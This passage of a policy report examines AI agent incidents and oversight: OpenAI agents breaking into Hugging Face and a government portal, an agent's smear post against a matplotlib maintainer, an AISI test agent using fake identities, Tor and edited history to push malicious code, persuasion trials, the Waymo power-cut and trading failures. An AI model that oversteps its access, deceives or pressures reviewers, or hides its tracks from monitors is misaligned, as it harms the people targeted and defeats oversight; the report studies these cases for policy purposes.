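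The privacy regulator had the clearest legal right to be told. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* mentions a statutory limit of 30 days for assessing a possible notifiable breach. But the notification scheme protects personal information, and on the evidence so far the agent did not reach any, so the briefing for the minister said that the incident had no regulatory implications. OpenAI had no comparable duty to disclose the incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose intrusions by their agents.

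Parliament could ask questions only after the announcement. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before its joint select committee on AI in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had held back because it wanted more of the facts first, and accepted that it should have given partial information sooner. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. By the time of the hearing, the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

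### What Australia has decided since

In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law. The federal police had not investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government plans a new AI safety regulator and compulsory incident reporting within a fixed time. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. The government is also considering a new "failure to prevent" offence, which Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* says would cover a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent. Legislation should follow in 2027, and the length of the reporting period is still unclear.

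A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days in which OpenAI knew and said nothing, but not the 54 days before that, because a duty to report starts when a company knows. It might even discourage companies from looking for incidents, which is presumably one reason for the protection from penalties. Looking is also expensive. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors. Small developers and most deployers could not do that.

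Along with the deadline, the law needs to specify who receives the reports. OpenAI's email reached the right agency through the wrong channel, and the agency then took nine days to tell others in the government. If the law sends reports to the new regulator, someone there will have to know that a flaw in a statistics portal should be reported to Services Australia the same night and to the Signals Directorate the next morning.

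### Whether these were only laboratory failures

Both incidents happened in OpenAI's internal tests, without the safeguards it applies to its customers' agents. OpenAI argues that they are therefore weak evidence of how its products behave. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, trained to be persistent and never meant for release. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software of Codex, its programming agent. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

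This argument is serious, and such attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary use. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and even a hundredfold reduction could leave many incidents at scale. If, hypothetically, one laboratory run in ten thousand went wrong, the rate in products would be one in a million, and a billion runs would still produce a thousand incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack, though with its safeguards reduced.

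The Medicare case is harder to dismiss because, while ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, this agent had to look up medical spending, something a customer might ask for on any working day. The first safeguard in OpenAI's products filters out dangerous requests before they reach the model, but this request was not dangerous. Only the later safeguards, the standing instructions and the review of risky actions, could have caught the agent's behavior.

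OpenAI should have found it easy to detect what its agents did in the laboratory, because it owned them, held the logs and employed the people watching them. It might notice sooner with a product, because products have stronger monitoring. The victim would still be no better able to find out for itself. Hugging Face could not see whose agents it was dealing with, and Services Australia did not see an agent at all.

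One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot. Whether the behaviour carries over into products depends partly on its cause. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the internal model for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour increased over one of the training runs. METR wants independent researchers to trace such causes after an incident and check whether the developer's remedies address them. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

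## Agents that put pressure on people: two software maintainers and the persuasion trials

In the Monterrey, Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the obstacles were passwords, filters and servers, but an obstacle can also be a person. Anyone can read, use and propose changes to open-source software, but its maintainers decide which changes to accept. In February and July 2026, agents trying to get code accepted began putting pressure on the maintainer.

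### A rejected contribution

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February, an account called MJ Rathbun asked to make a small change that might have made the library faster. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and have it work on their computers and across the internet. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib's maintainers want every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he had also set the task aside as practice for new programmers, and that writing it up took him longer than making the change would have.

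The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. In his first account, which Longterm Wiki preserves in part, Shambaugh says the agent went through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy and searched the internet for personal information to use against him. In the post, the agent blamed the rejection on insecurity and fear of competition, called it discrimination and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but left the post online.

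The post did not pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code, and the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having. The post worked better on onlookers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog, though this is only the impression of the person under attack. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and had to retract the article.

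### How much the agent decided alone

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh published the operator's statement with his own analysis, which is reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

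The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, check for replies on a schedule and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After the complaints started, the operator's only guidance to the agent was to act more professionally.

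The agent's personality came from a text file that it could edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an "asshole". The operator does not know when the line about standing down appeared. The file contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

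Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work. His blog, The Shamblog, reports that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, so a person was probably not at the keyboard. But the operator could have sent a single instruction in the seventh hour without leaving a trace in this data, and no outsider has the operator's messages. The operator also has a reason to play down their part.

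The agent most likely chose its target and method. The operator, who was the deployer in this case, had already given it a blog, a combative personality or the freedom to develop one, and standing permission to reply to people without asking first.

### Fake identities in a government test

From 25 to 28 July, an agent went further with a maintainer of another open-source project. It was running in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what advanced models can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. Staff had left internet access on so agents could download tools. They had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, to measure the models' full ability.

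Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. AISI gives the number of runs for two models, and subtracting those from the total gives the rest.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine in 43 is not a reliable rate. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Later agents found and used the messages, accounts and instructions it had left on GitHub, so the runs were not independent.

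That agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it couldn't do any damage.

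AISI found no resulting harm and warns against reading too much into the incident. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought it necessary. The technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Knowing this would help predict the model's future behaviour, but it would not change the fact that the maintainer faced fake colleagues.

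This is AISI's account of its own failure. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute declined interview requests, though it intends to have METR review the incident. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The attack on Shambaugh is some indication, although the operator's role is in doubt. The attack involved no malicious code or fake identities, but an agent in ordinary use tried to shame a maintainer into accepting its work.

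Both maintainers resisted the pressure, which supports having people review what agents produce. But AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. Human oversight usually relies on a reviewer who judges the system from outside, but an agent that can write to the reviewer can also try to change that judgment.

### The persuasion trials

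Researchers can measure how well models change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated the position again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

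All the human persuaders except the random online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

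| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

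The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

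The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with the participants. Among those who answered again about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. These results are reassuring about lasting opinions, but less so about approving code or making a payment,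 where a change of mind only has to last ten minutes.

Other reasons for caution are that the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, and that the donations were tiny. The format suited the AI, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better, and so might someone the listener already trusts.

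The trials also left out pressure tactics such as smears and invented colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade with information, so the results cannot show how often such tactics would work. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic, which is mildly encouraging for expert reviewers. Still, anyone who relies on a reviewer to remain unaffected by a long exchange with an agent should have evidence that the reviewer can.

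### Why this domain is the hardest to assess

In the trials, researchers could detect the AI's influence only by comparing participants with a control group, because someone who moved from 40 to 60 might have moved anyway. An investigator has no such comparison for the woman who accepted Flat 14 before six in the evening. Any harm to her would have resulted from her own decision, and she would probably say, correctly, that she chose the flat.

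Deceiving people may not leave the kind of trace that a break-in usually does, such as a changed file. Data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off the security alert at AISI, not the agent's fake identities. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub during the same attempt to get its code approved. Staff started reviewing its activity within minutes of the alert and stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. If the agent had deceived people over an ordinary connection, the general monitoring might have missed it.

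Investigators also cannot rely on the people affected to report an influence that they may not have noticed. Participants in the trials mostly failed to notice false claims.

Shambaugh did notice, and his case shows how much public reporting depends on the target. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), four of the six reports are his own posts, and the entry identifies neither the operator nor the model. He already knew he was dealing with an agent, understood the software and had time to write a reply the same day. Most people would lack at least one of those advantages. A low count of such incidents is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, and no evidence that they are common.

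A list of an agent's permissions is also less useful for predicting this kind of harm before deployment than for predicting harm to computer systems. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh using the same permissions to comment and blog that it used for its normal work. To foresee the attack, an assessor reviewing those permissions would have had to predict what the agent would write.

### Whether fraud, defamation and consumer law are enough

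Fraud, defamation and bullying customers were illegal long before AI agents, so this domain may not need its own laws. The two incidents and the trials test that argument in different ways.

Defamation law fits the attack on Shambaugh fairly well, at least where the post presented invented details as fact. Calling him insecure is closer to opinion, which the law often protects. But Shambaugh would need someone to sue, and the operator is still anonymous. A court might be able to make a platform reveal who held the account, though seeking such an order is a lot to ask of a volunteer. Once identified, the operator would reply that they had neither ordered the post nor read it, and countries differ on how much that defence would help.

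In the AISI case, it was clear who had deployed the agent, but fraud generally requires a dishonest person. The agent deceived people to solve a test, and AISI says none of its staff wanted it to deceive anyone. Negligence law might have applied if someone had suffered a loss, but nobody did.

Consumer law deals with businesses and their customers. It might well cover the made-up deadline in the letter about Flat 14, because a landlord's agent sent it to a prospective tenant. But it gives little protection to a software maintainer who is not buying anything.

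Existing law therefore covers more of the harm than critics tend to admit, but it is weakest at connecting an agent's act to a responsible person. The Shamblog calls for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, which platforms would have to enforce. Traceability would have helped Shambaugh more than a new definition of defamation. Traceability would not address persuasion that involves no lie and no sale, but a law banning such persuasion would be a bad one, because a charity's chatbot that raises three times as much as a canvasser by giving accurate facts is doing what charities have always tried to do.

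### China's rules on human-like services

The EU bans some manipulative AI systems, and its code of practice for general-purpose models includes a category for harmful manipulation. China has written separate rules for the influence of machines that behave like companions. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis, describes them as the first rules to treat human-like inducement as the core risk. The rules' stated concerns include users' emotional dependence, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

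According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, Article 2 covers services that imitate a natural person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. The December 2025 draft was broader because it did not require the interaction to be continuing.

The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. Article 13 requires them to identify risks to users promptly and respond, and Article 19 requires them to offer a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). China Daily reports that the rules add protection for minors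 and the elderly. It also reports that they ban content that harms "national honor" or incites subversion of state power, and these bans protect the state from its critics rather than users from manipulation.

Rules that require a service to file an assessment or offer an easy exit are useful well beyond China, because a regulator can check compliance without proving that anyone's mind changed, which is the hardest thing to measure. However, Dong and Wang (2026) find some of the concepts in the Chinese rules poorly defined and say it is unclear whom the rules cover. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and they want the protection of vulnerable users to take account of mental condition.

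The rules would probably not have applied to either maintainer's case, even in China. MJ Rathbun had a personality, but its operator was not offering the public a companion, and Shambaugh had no continuing emotional relationship with it. The AISI agent's fake identities imitated people to get code approved, not to provide companionship. The rules would probably not cover the debating AI in the trials either, since its conversations were short and about policy. The duties protect people who have chosen to use a service, and a right to leave a conversation would not have removed the post about Shambaugh from the internet.

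## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut: vehicles waiting for human answers

On 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, partly because their software sent questions to people faster than they could answer. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke into Hugging Face and Medicare without consulting anyone. Waymo is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A robotaxi is an AI agent whose one physical job is to carry a passenger to an address, choosing its own speed, its lane and when to cross junctions.

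### The evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of its customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes the car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it first started operating, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

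In January the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, asked what had gone wrong. Waymo (2026) replied with a timeline and some figures. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's side, on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well as the agency itself. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (Mass Transit, 2026) includes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained.

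| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.00 pm | First traffic lights go dark |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car in the way |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
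| 5.32 pm | Firefighters leave for a burning building; a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5.46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked unit |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports |
| 8.24 pm | The chief executive replies that the locations are clear |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, which seems inconsistent with the car at the substation and the calls from 3 pm. Waymo does not explain why the surge came at 5 pm, though the sun set at about that time. Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, presumably because cars returning to the depot still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

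Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had earlier refused to give such numbers, citing trade secrets. Not all of the stops happened at dark traffic lights, and some were due to ordinary traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo does not say how long the stops lasted, so the 96% could include cars that blocked a street for half an hour before driving off.

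City officials said that more than 60 cars had to be moved by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That number seems to come from the remaining 4%, which would make it an upper limit. It includes cars parked out of the way of traffic.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city says its records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work, but it also admits it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

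### How the queue grows

Waymo's answers do not include the number of requests or remote staff, so the following figures are hypothetical. If 60 requests arrive every minute and staff can clear 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after 30 minutes. At 40 a minute, staff would take another 15 minutes to reach the newest request.

More generally, if *a* requests arrive and staff clear *c* each minute, a request that arrives *t* minutes into the surge waits (*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c* minutes. Here the wait is half of *t*, so four minutes into the surge it reaches two minutes, the point at which the CPUC counts a stop as a stoppage. This happens even if nobody is slow or careless. The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fell to ten a minute after half an hour, staff would need another 20 minutes to clear the 600.

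A real queue would level off sooner, because a waiting car cannot reach another junction and send a new request. Suppose the 60 requests a minute come from 1,200 cars that each send one for every 20 minutes of driving. The queue then settles at about 400 cars, each waiting ten minutes at a junction. Staff can keep up only because this third of the fleet is stopped, which leaves 800 moving cars sending 40 requests a minute.

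Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspected a problem of this kind before Waymo published its account. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause even longer delays than a staff shortage would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A first-come, first-served queue might send help to a car that cannot move until someone frees the one in front. Avoiding this requires treating the cars as one fleet instead of separate vehicles.

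### One cause for every car

A capacity of 40 answers a minute would look generous on an ordinary day. If each of the 1,200 hypothetical cars sent one request every two hours, staff would receive about ten a minute. One car might meet unusual roadworks while another was stuck behind a badly parked van. As long as such problems are independent, the total would practically never reach 40 in a minute. But a power cut makes every car send requests six times as often in the same hour, which raises the total to about 60 a minute. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The calculation that justified the staffing level doesn't apply here because it assumes that the cars' problems are independent.

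The power cut also weakened the other safeguards. The city's emergency line received about 40% more calls than usual, so dispatchers had less time to spend on hold with Waymo, and Waymo's own facilities lost power. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote help.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would help, but in the hypothetical case Waymo would need 50% more, and the additional staff would have almost nothing to do on most days.

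Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests instead. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there no longer need to request confirmation at dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. This is probably the better remedy for power cuts, since an alert at the start of a surge is far more useful than one half an hour later. But marking a region removes a human check when the streets are most disorderly. Waymo's best evidence that the cars can manage without it is that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, though the company does not say how many of those crossings a person had confirmed.

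### When standing still is not safe

Waiting is easy to defend for a single car, because a car that enters a junction at the wrong moment when the traffic lights are out could kill someone, while waiting mostly just delays people. It is harder to defend when the car is blocking an ambulance, because that delay could also endanger someone's life.

Industry standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car should reach when it cannot complete its trip. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the usual scale of driving automation instead of level 4, at which a car is supposed to reach a safe state without human help.

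Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law provides for halting machines, examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional means. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentages depend on the accuracy of their classifications. San Francisco fits the pattern for physical harm, although the cars there had already stopped. Waymo had the right to suspend its service but no quick way to get hundreds of cars off the road.

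### What road-vehicle oversight does well

California's oversight of robotaxis is strict compared with the oversight of software agents. A company first needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive on public roads, and then one from the CPUC to carry passengers. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, explains that if the DMV suspends a company's permit, the company's CPUC permit lapses automatically.

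The permits set an operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive, such as the area, types of road, speeds and weather. A company must submit an updated safety plan to expand the domain of its driverless passenger service. Under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, makers of ordinary-sized vehicles must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply for commercial service.

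After a collision, the operator has one day to report to the CPUC and the federal road safety agency, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. A recall obliges the manufacturer to correct a safety defect in every affected vehicle, which for a robotaxi can mean a software update. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, mentions one from earlier that December, after some Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Because the cars share software, a whole fleet can fail in the same way, but the company can also repair every car at once.

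After a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in 2023, regulators used the strongest of these powers and revoked Cruise's permit. Cruise eventually closed its service.

The scheme also makes it easy to find the responsible company. San Francisco's mayor knew whose cars were in the way and could text the chief executive. By contrast, Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents were in its servers, and the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is still anonymous.

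### What the permits left out

The robotaxis needed working traffic lights, or enough remote staff to help when the lights were out. The operating domains that companies must publish cover place, time of day, road type, weather and speed, but not electricity or remote staffing. The legal definition of these domains allows for other constraints, so a regulator could have added these two.

The CPUC regulates both PG&E and robotaxi services, so it had the authority to ask how a failure of one would affect the other. Oversight can therefore remain divided by sector even within a single regulator, if each permit has its own form and no form includes questions about the other sectors.

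More data of the usual kind would not have helped much. The CPUC already required companies to report stoppages, and Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Those miles are good evidence of how one car copes with ordinary traffic, but little evidence of how several hundred cars cope when a third of the city loses power, because such outages are rare and affect all the cars at once.

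Dispatchers had a smaller problem with the hotline during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when they called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

### Rules since the power cut

Several of the April rules deal with what went wrong. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, train remote staff to a set standard and report immobilised vehicles. When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed without suspending its permit. The department was already drafting rules for remote operation when the power failed in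 December, so the April rules are not simply a response to the power cut.

The 30-second limit would have spared dispatchers most of their time on hold. The emergency zones are less certain to help. On 20 December the city had sent companies two messages to avoid the area around the burning building, and a Waymo car still blocked the street. The new orders are binding, but a car stuck in a queue for remote help cannot easily obey one. Leaving a zone that covers a third of the city also means crossing many dark junctions.

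San Francisco had asked for more: emergency plans that grow with fleet size, data on where and how long cars stop, and joint exercises to test the plans. The DMV's summary of its rules mentions no such plans or exercises. Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that required new rules, because the company had already made improvements. The CPUC's September proposal covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, operating domains, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not power cuts. SB 1246, a bill in the California Legislature, proposed requiring operators to remove an obstructing car within five minutes if it can drive and within 30 if it needs towing or staff on site.

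The DMV's emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor asked the state for standards for major events and emergencies. On 17 November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the DMV had issued the order after encounters with construction zones.

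A day later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A storm, like a power cut, affects many cars at once, but marking a region as having no electricity doesn't help a car in deep water. The exercises San Francisco proposed would be more likely to find such problems in advance, because the city's emergency planners could rehearse a flood or an earthquake instead of waiting for one.

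## Automated trading: rules for decisions faster than people

Waymo's cars stood in the street until a person answered, but a trading program cannot wait for a person because the price it is reacting to may last less than a second. Stock exchanges have therefore used automatic halts since 1988, the year after a worldwide crash. Regulators added most of today's controls after two failures, in 2010 and 2012. The programs in those two failures followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, but they acted faster than their owners could track. Official investigators reconstructed their actions almost second by second.

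### The crash of 6 May 2010

On that afternoon US share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They published their staffs' findings on 30 September (CFTC and SEC, 2010), and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

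At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had used manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

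Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and at 2.41 pm started selling them. Few other buyers were left, so the firms' programs traded with each other. In one 15-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more.

The selling program treated all this as a busy market. If volume rises from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute only because the same contracts change hands twice, a 9% rule raises the next minute's sales from 4,500 to 9,000, though nobody new wants to buy. The extra sales push down the price, the fast traders sell to protect themselves, and volume rises again. By 2.45 pm, the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level.

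At 28 seconds past 2.45, the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where all E-Minis trade, paused the contract for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price steadied and began to rise. The selling program had sold 35,000 contracts before the pause, at about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2.51, at roughly 6,700 a minute, while the price was rising. The size of the order therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the earlier fall, which happened when buyers were scarce.

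In 2015 US authorities accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of helping to cause the crash by placing orders he never meant to fill. An opinion piece from S&P Global argued that he probably made the crash worse, but that his alleged orders, worth at most $200 million, were too small to have caused it.

The CME's pause covered futures but not shares. Many firms that trade shares had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their programs so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Some firms resumed trading cautiously, but many stayed out. Sell orders still arriving were then matched with placeholder bids, which firms post at absurdly low prices because they must always quote some price. In 20 minutes, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at least 60% away from their earlier prices, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Exchanges cancelled those trades after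 the close, when the main indices were down only about 3% on the day.

In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, faulted the firms' trading pauses for coming at different times and in different ways. Each pause was sensible for the firm that used it, but together they removed buyers from the market while sellers remained.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

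Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost over $460 million in one morning. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never retested Power Peg. The new software reused the setting that had switched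 Power Peg on.

When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders carrying that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server, and it could not detect when to stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others.

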